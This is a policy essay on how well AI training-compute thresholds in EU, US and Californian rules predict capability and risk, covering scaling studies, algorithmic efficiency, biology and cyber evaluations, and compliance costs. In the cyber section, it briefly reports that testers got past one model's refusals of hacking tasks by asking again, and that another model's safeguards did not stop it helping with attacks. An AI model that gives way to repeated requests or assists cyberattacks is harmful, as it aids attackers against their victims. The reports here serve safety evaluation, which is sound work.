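*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the largest recent attempt to separate the effect of compute from other influences. It compares the scores of 809 models, released between October 2022 and March 2025, on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. A regression divides the differences in score between compute, progress shared by the whole field, the developer's own methods, and an unexplained remainder. A tenfold increase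 in compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2, which would raise a score of 50% to 69%.

Compute accounted for 32% of the variation in scores across all the models, and 45% among major developers. Mertens and colleagues also report that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. They calculated the frontier figure differently, by taking the best model near the start of the period and the best near the end and working out how much of each one's score the regression attributes to compute. This shows that the leading models' performance came mainly from scale, but not that compute can correctly rank the leading models of a given month.

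After accounting for developer and release period, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times as much compute to match one at the 90th percentile. That difference is larger than the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds.

Many models fall short of their potential, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, asked what developers can achieve with a given amount of compute. They used about 7,000 versions of mostly open-weight models and six benchmarks to estimate the score that 98% of models stay below at each level of pre-training compute. They then checked whether those estimates held for models released in the following months.

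The old ceiling held on four of the six benchmarks, with between 96% and 100% of the newer models scoring below it. On mathematics, newer models kept exceeding it. Zhang and colleagues also found that larger models sometimes scored worse than smaller ones after pre-training alone, but the best scores after post-training rose much more consistently with compute.

This is good evidence that compute limits what a developer can achieve, but the main tests looked only about three months ahead, and a threshold in a statute has to last for years. Compute also improved the predictions less than one might expect, since using one ceiling for every model, regardless of compute, raised the average penalty for wrong predictions by only about a quarter.

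### From test scores to useful work

Individual benchmarks go out of date quickly as models reach the top of the scale. The Epoch Capabilities Index therefore combines many of them into one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which assumes that

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores rise on that benchmark, and σ is the S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The team fitted these values to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

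The index is calculated without using training compute, so any connection between the two is a finding, not an assumption. Capability on the index rises by roughly the same amount each time compute is multiplied by a given factor. Based on three families of Meta's Llama models, each family trained by one method, ten times the compute adds an estimated 0.39 to a model's score. On the same scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, scores 2.65.

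To find out whether the index reflects useful ability, the team compared it with time horizons, a measure from the research organisation METR. A model's time horizon is how long a person would need to do the tasks that the model completes at a chosen success rate. The index predicted time horizons well, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. The R² was 0.75 for GPQA Diamond alone and 0.62 for the median single benchmark. SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, predicted them less accurately than guessing the average would. If the Llama estimate holds for other models, ten times the compute would multiply the time horizon by about four.

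Measuring capability with benchmarks is the weakest step in predicting it from training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues note that benchmarks often lack realism, cover only a small part of the work people pay for, and lean towards mathematics and reasoning. A single index score also hides specialisation. For example, Anthropic's Claude models did better on coding than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test that uses images. Epoch AI found that individual benchmarks had a median correlation of 0.90 with the index, but the lowest was 0.46. Even these figures make the index look more reliable than it is, because it is built from the same benchmarks.

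### Why the link has loosened

Better algorithms are the oldest reason that models trained with equal compute differ in capability. Denain found that newer models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral Small 3 beat older ones trained with the same compute on both benchmarks he used.

Developers also improve models after pre-training. In 2024, Heim and Koessler cited estimates that such improvements can be worth 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Those estimates predate reasoning models, which are trained further to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training. In its illustrative example, a developer that spends $2 million on post-training could cut pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million without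 losing performance. The estimate is rough and depends on the benchmark.

Small models can also improve a lot with extra training. Erben and colleagues describe a model with 1.3 billion parameters whose score on a school mathematics test rose from 45% to 68% after extra training that used about 2% of the original compute. But they say small models seem less flexible than larger ones outside the area they were tuned for.

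Capability also depends on how much computation a model uses when it answers. A reasoning model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, and a user who allows it more often gets a better answer. The training total excludes this computation, so one training-compute figure can correspond to several levels of ability.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But heavier post-training and longer reasoning arrived within the same few months, so it is hard to say how much each contributed. One of the four measures Epoch AI examined also showed no acceleration.

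GPT-5 probably took less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published either figure, but Epoch AI considers this very likely, though it calls the exact numbers uncertain. Yet GPT-5 was clearly better. Ho, Denain and colleagues rate its capability at 2.65 and GPT-4.5's at 2.09. Their central estimate is that a gain of that size would have taken about 28 times as much compute if training methods had stayed the same, with estimates ranging from 16 to 106 times across the three Llama families.

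Epoch AI thinks that OpenAI focused on post-training a smaller model because this gave better returns and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Post-training a model the size of GPT-4.5 in the same way would have taken more time, data and experiments than OpenAI could spare. The comparison with GPT-4.5 covers only the final training run. OpenAI's projected spending on all research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 may well have taken more compute in total.

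There had already been signs that larger models were not always more capable. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer in *Where have the really big AI models gone?* that he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Epoch AI expected the reversal to be temporary because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large share of the total, and further growth would then require bigger training runs again.

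### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Researchers estimate gains in algorithmic efficiency indirectly, by working out how much of an improvement extra compute should have produced and crediting the rest to algorithms. The estimate therefore also includes the effects of better data and of any errors in the compute figures.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given prediction error halved about every eight months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year. Mertens and colleagues found a 7.5-fold gain shared by the whole field between their earliest and latest groups of models, or roughly 3.5-fold per year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also estimates about 3.5-fold per year, based on METR's time horizons. This figure includes post-training, unlike the one from prediction error, but its estimate of what compute contributes is based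 on only two model families. Ho, Denain and colleagues used the capabilities index to estimate about sixfold per year, with a range from one (no progress) to 50.

The last column of this table applies each rate to the three years since EU negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

| Estimate | Measure of performance | Yearly reduction in compute needed | Compute needed in December 2026 to match a 10^25 model of December 2023 |
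|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Prediction error | 2.7-fold | 5 × 10^23 |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro | About 3.5-fold | 2 × 10^23 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | Time horizon | About 3.5-fold | 2 × 10^23 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Capabilities index | About 6-fold | 5 × 10^22 |

The last column is only an illustration, since nobody knows whether these rates have held. At the top of the range, 50-fold per year, a model could now match the 10^25 FLOP models of 2023 with less than a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3, which is not believable. That estimate comes from the Llama 3.1 family, and the team is itself suspicious of it. But even the slowest central estimate implies that the compute needed falls twentyfold in three years.

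There may be no single rate of algorithmic progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed well-known improvements from small models one at a time and measured how much more compute each model then needed to reach the same performance. Including improvements taken from other studies, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain in efficiency at small scale, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

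They attribute most of the difference to improvements that help more at larger scale. The main one was the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed about eight times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loose error target and 29 times as much to reach a stricter one. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this dependence on scale as conclusively shown. That seems too strong, because the largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the figures for large models are extrapolations.

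Mertens and colleagues seem to find the opposite. Among major developers, the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score fell 50-fold in about two years, and they conclude that better methods matter most for smaller models. The two results can both be right, because Gundlach and colleagues mostly tested changes in architecture and measured prediction error, while a benchmark score also reflects better data and large "teacher" models that help train small ones. If this explains the difference, a small developer gains little from new architectures but a great deal from other developers' large models, and capable models will keep appearing below any fixed threshold.

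### Ranking models at one moment

A fixed threshold such as 10^25 therefore cannot mark a fixed level of ability for long. But a law may only need to identify the most advanced models of the day. Efficiency gains across the whole field don't matter for that purpose, as long as the best models are still among those trained with the most compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds this way, to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models. They think tracking a specific level of ability over time is much harder.

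Training compute is a poor predictor of how models rank within that leading group. GPT-4.5 ranks tenth among the 17 notable models that Ho, Denain and colleagues list, behind o3-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. According to Epoch AI, most of the best models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 were trained with less than three times as much compute as GPT-4, while the largest training runs grew about fivefold per year. Some of the models trained with the most compute, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat competitors' best models.

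Training compute predicts capability better when the differences in compute are large. A model trained with a thousandth of the leaders' compute is very unlikely to be among the most capable general-purpose models, and the ceiling that Zhang and colleagues found supports this. Prediction is harder for models within a factor of about 100 of the largest runs. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a forum post, estimates that DeepSeek-R1-0528 and Kimi K2, two Chinese models from 2025, each took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP of pre-training, 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. Post-training took about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's original R1, according to Erben and colleagues. If the same was true of R1-0528, its total was about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, below the European threshold.

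At any given time, training compute is a rough guide to which models are most capable. A threshold set well below the compute used in the largest training runs will probably catch most of the leading models, but it will also catch some that are no longer impressive and miss a few efficient ones. That is good enough for a first test if the regulator has another way to find the models the threshold misses.

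### The missing figures for closed models

These studies have the worst coverage of the models that matter most to regulators. Mertens and colleagues' data stop in March 2025, before GPT-5. Zhang and colleagues include models released up to March 2026, but the new ones are open-weight. Denain left OpenAI's o1 and many other top models out of his trends because he had no compute estimates for them. According to a reply in the discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, compute data are much more limited for closed models, especially recent ones.

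As a result, nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how closely compute and capability are correlated among the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI's prediction that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-4.5 is hard to check for the same reason. The correlation probably looks stronger than it is because many of the missing models rely heavily on post-training and on reasoning at the time of use.

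The European Commission is better placed to find out how well compute predicts capability, because developers of models above its threshold must report the models' training compute and evaluate them. The Commission could use both sets of figures to test how well its threshold works, even if it had to keep the data for individual models secret.

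## How well training compute predicts risk

The case for compute thresholds also assumes that more capable models have more potential to cause large-scale harm. Potential is only part of risk, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines as the likelihood of harm combined with its severity. Some industries put numbers on both. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent a plane from flying on and landing safely should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody can yet reliably estimate such a probability for a general-purpose AI model.

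The calculation is simple in principle. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) divides a danger, such as a biological attack, into the separate routes by which it could happen:

expected harm = sum over all routes of (probability of the route × harm it would cause)

Each route requires an attacker to want to cause harm, find a model that will help, obtain materials, do the laboratory work and avoid getting caught. A better model might greatly improve the attacker's plan, but if the attacker can't do the laboratory work, the route is hardly more likely to end in harm.

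### What stands between capability and harm

Two models with identical abilities can therefore pose very different risks. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse and ban users, but nobody can do this once the model is available to download. Safeguards help only if users can't easily remove them. Most users don't want to hurt anyone, so the risk depends on how many do, and on their skills and money. Software owners can reduce the risk by using the same models to find and fix security holes before attackers exploit them. Governments that regulate uses instead of models recognise that a mistake does more damage in some settings than in others.

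Heim and Koessler call risk "highly contextual" for reasons like these. A count of training operations includes none of them.

Even a description of a dangerous ability can be a poor guide to risk. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for models that significantly help people produce novel chemical or biological weapons. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that this threshold, read literally, already covers its Opus 4.7 and "many models already" available. Anthropic appears to be trying to judge the underlying risk rather than applying the wording literally.

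### A chain of proxies

Training compute correlates with prediction error, which correlates with capability, which correlates with risk. None of these correlations is perfect, so Heim and Koessler conclude that training compute is "only a very crude proxy for risk".

An example with invented numbers shows how quickly the connection weakens. Suppose that each of the three links has a correlation of 0.8, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. In a linear model where each stage depends only on the one before it, the correlation between compute and risk is the product of the three:

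0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

With an overall correlation of 0.51, compute would account for only about a quarter of the variation in risk (0.51² ≈ 0.26). If the quantities also followed bell curves, the model with more compute would be the riskier one in about two out of three randomly chosen pairs. If the correlation between capability and risk were 0.4 instead, the overall correlation would fall to 0.26, and the model with more compute would be the riskier one in only 58% of pairs.

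Nobody has measured the real correlations. The assumption that each stage depends only on the one before it is probably wrong, because compute is also connected to risk in ways that don't involve capability. A developer that can afford a huge training run can also afford to monitor its users, which lowers risk, but it may also reach far more users, which raises risk.

### Hooker's objections and the replies

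In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concludes that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Heim and Koessler respond that the essay raises relevant problems but lacks nuance about what thresholds are for and describes existing laws inaccurately. They name Hooker in only a few places, so most of the replies below are their positions on the same issues.

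Hooker mainly argues that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, because small models keep getting better. Among models with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the best score on one public leaderboard rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. Heim and Koessler expect the relationship to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust. They also think improvements after pre-training are unlikely to let a model skip several generations of compute growth. Hooker seems closer to right about the pace of change, since GPT-5 clearly outperformed GPT-4.5, probably with less training compute.

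Hooker also objects that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26. Scientists can't predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Some harms that grow with model size, such as toxic text and leaks of memorised personal data, already occur far below both thresholds. Heim and Koessler, like Anderljung and colleagues, treat the uncertainty as a reason for scrutiny, and would raise the threshold if the largest models turn out not to be dangerous. This is a good argument for examining the largest models, but it doesn't support any particular threshold.

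When Hooker wrote, no model in use had met the American threshold. She worried that governments with few technical staff would concentrate on speculative dangers and neglect the harms of existing models. Heim and Koessler answer that most AI rules should not depend on compute. For example, rules on hiring systems should deal with discrimination, and privacy and copyright rules should apply to every general-purpose model. Such rules would formally cover present harms, but a regulator with only a few experts would still have to decide what those experts work on.

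Another objection is that compute thresholds don't account for safety training. Two models trained with the same number of operations fall under the same rules, even if only one has learned to refuse dangerous requests. Heim and Koessler don't consider this a flaw in an initial filter, because later tests can distinguish the two models, and the developer of the safer one can then drop unnecessary precautions. Their answer works only if the law includes this second stage of testing.

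Training compute also excludes what happens when people use a model. Hooker points out that a user can connect a model to a search tool or give it entire books to read, including sensitive biological data, without adding to the training total. Heim and Koessler would set the threshold perhaps ten times lower to leave room for later improvements, and would test models with those improvements in place. That margin can allow for general improvements in technique, but not for whatever a particular user adds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) repeats the objection and extends it to distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one.

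Hooker also argues that risk depends on the whole system, which may combine several models with tools and other software, while a threshold applies to one model at a time. There is little disagreement on this point. Heim and Koessler want regulators to choose a threshold based on what finished products such as ChatGPT can do, and to regulate many risks at the point where people apply the models.

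As an alternative, Hooker proposes ranking models on an index of several measures and examining the top 5% to 10% each year. Heim and Koessler are open to combining compute with other measures, but test results and user numbers become available too late to use in an initial filter.

Both sides reject compute as the sole measure of risk. They disagree about whether such a crude proxy is still useful, which depends largely on how mild the consequences of crossing the threshold are. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that researchers more widely are also divided. Some favour well-designed compute thresholds, some oppose them, and others would accept them only alongside more direct measures of risk.

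### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best evidence on whether a capable model makes a biological attack easier comes from a randomised trial. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little or no laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that simulate the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. All the participants could use the internet, and half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers. The participants received no laboratory training except in safety.

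Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. In the cell-growing task, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of those without it, but this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed.

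These results don't rule out that AI helps. The team had expected 19% of the internet group to complete the core tasks, but so few did that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It also tested novices using models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about experts or newer models. The participants had a working laboratory and a stock of materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain.

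By contrast, the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that in written tests, models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry, writing laboratory protocols and solving problems with experiments. In the trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some techniques are easier to learn by watching. Models often gave participants incorrect DNA sequences, which a novice may not recognise as wrong. Participants who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells.

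Training compute explains little of the trial's results. One of the available models, GPT-4.5, was probably trained with more than 10^26 operations, yet participants struggled mostly because they lacked practical skill and had difficulty getting good answers from the models. Participants could switch freely between models, so we can't tell from the trial whether a model trained with more compute would have helped them more.

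### Cyberattacks and open-weight models

Cyberattacks don't require laboratory skills, so a model's abilities translate into harm more directly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares models on 70 short hacking tasks and on longer simulated attacks. One simulation is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

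GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the long simulation it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025, AISI had found a gap of six to ten months. The simulated networks lacked active defenders, so success there doesn't mean a model could break into a well-protected company.

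An open-weight model that only matches an older closed one can still pose a greater risk of misuse, because its developer no longer controls the copies. The Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past this by asking again. On tasks that both V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 solved every time, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker with a fixed budget could make many more attempts with V4-Pro.

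The same pattern appears in a joint British and American test of Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3 was much worse than the leading American models at exploiting software flaws but better than GLM-5.2, and that its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks. The American models would rank first by ability, but their rank by risk would also depend on who can use each model and under what controls.

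AISI's comparison gives no training-compute figures, so it can't show how closely compute tracks hacking ability. But its results fit a narrower argument for compute thresholds. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written when GPT-4 was a leading model, argues that new dangers will probably appear first in the models trained with the most compute. AISI has consistently found the strongest hacking abilities in closed models, and some of the largest jumps it has seen came in April 2026 from two of these, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If those two were also among the models trained with the most compute, a compute threshold would have flagged them before similar abilities reached open-weight models. Compute may therefore predict where a new danger will first appear better than it predicts how dangerous a particular model is. If defenders use the months before open-weight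 models catch up to prepare well, the same ability will be less dangerous by the time it reaches them.

### Small dangerous models and large harmless ones

Specialised biological models are the clearest example of models that may be dangerous despite using little training compute. They learn from protein or DNA sequences and can predict the effects of mutations or design new proteins and genes. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years combined. Heim and Koessler say such tools generally need about a hundredth of the training compute of general-purpose models. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that they are often open-weight, which makes safeguards hard to enforce.

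The risk from these tools depends mainly on what they learn and who can use them. Someone with a design for a dangerous protein still has to obtain the DNA and do the laboratory work that most of Hong's novices failed at. A trained biologist is more likely to manage both, so a design tool may add more risk when an expert uses it, while a chatbot may help a beginner more. Neither effect depends much on whether training took 10^22 or 10^24 operations.

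There are also large models with little of the dangerous ability that worries legislators most. Researchers estimate that training GPT-4 took more than 10^25 operations, yet Transformer wrote that the model was known to be unable to design biological weapons. A developer may also spend compute on harmless improvements. Hooker notes that each added language tends to require more training, so a threshold can penalise a developer for serving speakers of more languages.

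Missing a small dangerous model is the more serious mistake, because that model never reaches the tests that a threshold triggers.

### Would separate thresholds for each field help?

One possible fix is to set lower thresholds for fields where small models may be dangerous. The rescinded American order did this for biology, with a threshold of 10^23 operations. Heim and Koessler suggest that for any such threshold, more compute should reliably make models in that field riskier, and the rule should not cover so many developers that it becomes unworkable.

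Training compute thresholds are poorly suited to specialised biological tools. There is little research on how these tools improve with compute, and the quality of their data matters much more than it does for general-purpose models. They also take little compute to train, so a threshold low enough to catch them would cover many developers. Heim and Koessler see a somewhat better case for thresholds on large language models trained heavily on biological sequences, but the evidence for this is also thin.

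The American compute threshold for biological models seems to have been a poor guide to risk. Hooker reports that xTrimoPGLM, a protein model, exceeded it by a factor of six without appearing to pose a clearly different risk from earlier models. A developer could also have avoided the threshold by keeping biological data below half of the training data. Galactica-120B, which has some ability to work with biological sequences, would probably have fallen outside the rule for this reason.

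Hooker cites evidence that code-writing ability improves fairly predictably with compute, so a compute threshold might track hacking ability. But the models that hack best in AISI's tests are general-purpose, and a rule for specialised models would miss them.

For biological tools, regulators would probably do better to start by assessing what each tool can do. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, describes proposals to identify the riskiest tools, assess them and give unrestricted access only to researchers with relevant expertise. It suggests that governments might begin with voluntary guidelines and risk assessments based on published research. Some developers have already excluded pathogen data from their training sets. These measures can't recall tools that people have already downloaded, so governments also need defences that work whatever model an attacker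 uses, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

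## What crossing the line should decide, and who bears the cost

Training compute is a crude proxy for risk, so any threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. How much those mistakes matter depends on what the law requires of developers whose models exceed the threshold.

### Filter or final decision

Heim and Koessler say compute can serve either as an initial filter, where crossing the threshold leads to a closer look at the model and the findings determine the safeguards, or as the final determinant, where compute alone determines them. They want to use it almost entirely as a filter, so that regulators can see which potentially risky models companies are building and make those companies spend enough on understanding them. They would also allow some precautions based on compute alone, such as protection against theft, if the developer can drop them once tests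 show they are unnecessary.

Existing laws mix the two roles. In California, the number of operations used in training determines a general-purpose model's legal status but not which safeguards it needs, so it makes sense to judge each duty separately.

### An example with 200 models

Suppose that developers release 200 models in a year and that 10 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows which. A compute threshold selects 40 of the 200, including nine of the 10 dangerous ones. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

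| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 9 | 31 | 40 |
| Below the threshold | 1 | 159 | 160 |
| Total | 10 | 190 | 200 |

The threshold makes dangerous models much easier to find. They are 5% of the whole group, 22.5% of the models above the line and 0.6% of those below it. But a regulator who treated every model above the line as dangerous would be wrong about more than three-quarters of them.

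If selection leads to an evaluation, the developers of the 31 harmless models pay for a test and lose some time. The tests will make mistakes too. Say they catch eight of the nine dangerous models and wrongly flag three of the 31 harmless ones. The regulator then restricts 11 models, and the other 28 harmless models reach the market.

If selected models are banned, all nine dangerous ones stay off the market, and so do all 31 harmless ones. Compared with testing, a ban blocks one more dangerous model and 28 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if the one dangerous model would do more harm than the 28 harmless ones would do good. Someone who thinks a single model could cause human extinction might accept that tradeoff, and MIRI's proposed cap rests on roughly that judgement. A ban is much harder to justify for smaller harms, even serious ones.

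Evaluating the models also gives the regulator 40 results a year, which can show whether the line is in the right place, while a ban provides none. Neither policy addresses the dangerous model below the line.

### The matching principle

Heim and Koessler's general rule is that duties triggered by a cruder proxy should cost less and be easier to reverse. A more accurate measure, such as a test of what the model can do, can support duties that are costlier and harder to reverse. They add that, other things equal, stricter duties call for a higher threshold, so that fewer developers are subject to them.

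They make an exception for thresholds high enough to affect only a few rich companies. Egan and Heim's scheme, for instance, would use compute to decide which large cloud companies must check their customers.

The table orders five common duties. Heim and Koessler discuss the first three in roughly these terms, and the last two extend their reasoning.

| Duty | Cost to the developer of a harmless model | Can the developer get back to where it was? | Suitable on compute alone? |
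|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Staff time | Almost entirely | Yes |
| Evaluation | Staff, outside testers and some delay | The money is gone, but the results are useful | Yes |
| Security for the model's parameters | Possibly large, and continuing | Yes, by relaxing the measures later | As a precaution, until tests are complete |
| Independent audit | Fees every year, and access for outsiders | Yes, once the audits stop | Only for developers that can clearly afford it |
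| Restriction on release | Lost sales and lost time | No, since competitors may have moved ahead | No, the regulator also needs evidence of danger |

Order 14110 was consistent with the principle because it required reports. Heim and Koessler point out that having to report security measures and test results pushed companies to protect and test their models without ordering them to. The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, according to its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024). Even a light duty can be slow to end. Under the proposed rule, a company that no longer met the conditions would have had to keep filing until it had sent seven quarterly reports with nothing new in them, which takes nearly two years.

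California's SB 53 also fits well, even though it offers no exemption, because disclosure burdens developers little. The FRONTIER Act would require audits only of developers with large AI budgets and would allow emergency orders only after a finding of danger. SB 1047 fit only partly, because its bar on release depended on a model's risk but its audits and shutdown requirement applied to any model above the compute and cost thresholds. The abandoned AI Diffusion Framework fit worst. It would have required an export licence without any evidence that a particular model was dangerous, although its exemption for weaker models softened this somewhat.

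The EU's rules are harder to judge. In 2024, Heim and Koessler considered them mostly consistent with the principle, but wanted the codes of practice to make the duties to reduce risks and secure the model depend on test results. They also relied on the developer's right to drop its precautions after showing, for example through evaluations, that its model poses no systemic risk. That right is narrower than they suggested, because the developer must often make its case before it has a finished model to evaluate.

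The EU also attaches heavier duties to a lower threshold than California does, which is the opposite of what follows from the principle. Lightening the duties or raising the threshold would reduce the mismatch, and people in Europe are already calling for a higher threshold.

### What compliance costs

Compute thresholds are supposed to place duties on developers who can afford them. Testing whether they do requires estimating the costs of compliance and training, both of which are uncertain.

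The official American estimate covers only reporting. The Commerce Department estimated that its proposed rule would take 5,000 hours a year in total, shared among zero to 15 companies (Rinehart 2025, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*). With 15 companies, each would spend about 333 hours. The department didn't convert the hours into dollars, but at the $100.61 an hour that a California impact assessment used for lawyers (also cited by Rinehart), 333 hours would cost about $33,500. That is 0.05% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimate for the computing in a training run of 10^26 operations. If one company did all 5,000 hours, it would pay about $500,000, or 0.7%.

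The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups told the department that its estimate was much too low. The only dollar figure from business that Rinehart cites comes from Peko Wan, whose company helps shops accept cryptocurrency. Wan's estimate was $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. That would be about 1% of the computing cost. Rinehart, who thinks official estimates tend to be too optimistic, asked three chatbots to estimate the work in the role of compliance officers, and their answers ranged from 280 to 1,140 hours for the first year. AEI's *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* used a similar method for the RAISE Act and got 1,070 to 2,810 hours.

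The chatbot figures are weak evidence because a chatbot has no records of what compliance required. But these critics want to show that the burden is heavy, and their highest estimate is 2,810 hours. At the same hourly rate, that costs $283,000, or 0.4% of the computing cost. Anyone who can pay for a run of 10^26 operations can therefore afford the reporting.

Evaluations cost more. In its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft rules, which it considered the strictest version under negotiation. For a model trained with 10^24 operations, it assumed that five extra staff on San Francisco salaries would spend three months on internal evaluations, costing about €362,500. Outside evaluators would add about €101,000, and documentation and quality management would add €360,000. The Future Society also assumed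 that internal evaluations would take a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute.

The Future Society divided these costs by the developer's total investment and called the result negligible. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, more than 80% of that investment went to chips and other hardware, which the developer keeps after training. The Future Society argued in its memo that this purchase should count because leading developers often have to buy their own chips, since cloud companies lack big enough clusters. If the developer can rent chips instead, the costs are a much larger share of its investment. The last column below uses Heim and Koessler's rental prices and treats one euro as equal to one dollar.

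| Training compute | Estimated compliance cost | Share of total investment | Share of chip rental for the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | €0.82 million | 1.34% | About 120% |
| 10^25 | €0.98 million | 0.42% | About 14% |
| 10^26 | €1.41 million | 0.07% | About 2% |

Neither share is quite right, because the first counts hardware that will also train other models and the second leaves out staff. Adding the memo's staff costs of €41 million to the rental price gives a share of about 2% at 10^25 operations. A startup with a tenth of those staff costs would pay about 9%, which it would notice but could probably afford. At 10^24, the same startup would pay about 17%.

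The Future Society supports strict rules and used the memo to argue for them. Its cost estimate covers only part of a draft that differs from the final Act. The estimate includes no separate cost for protecting a model against theft, which may be among the most expensive of the final duties, or for delay. The Future Society also assumed that outside evaluation would become a routine service, like a product audit.

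Much of the disagreement about compliance costs comes from what each side counts as new. The Future Society left out the testing that companies were already doing. ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021) describes an earlier dispute of this kind over the Commission's estimate for high-risk systems, which fall under a different part of the AI Act. Ben Mueller of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, included the hundreds of thousands of euros needed to set up a quality management system. Commission staff replied that including this cost would be misleading because most companies already had such a system. Both calculations can be correct, but a startup is less likely to have one already.

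There is still no good estimate of what it costs to comply with the rules now in force above 10^25. According to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, the Code of Practice gives no cost estimate and says only that work on systemic risks "merits significant investment of time and resources". The same article cites a German government estimate of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year afterwards, but that too is for high-risk systems. On the available numbers, the premise holds easily for disclosure at 10^26 and probably for evaluation at 10^25, but it would fail for many developers at 10^24.

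### Newsom's veto

The best-known official criticism of compute thresholds is Governor Newsom's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024). Newsom asked whether a law should select models by the cost and amount of computing or by "the system's actual risks". He argued that focusing on the largest models could give the public a "false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed "the most basic functions".

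Newsom wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He accepted that the state might need its own law, but wanted it to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California’s AI safety bill* reported that Wiener, the bill's author, called the veto a "setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

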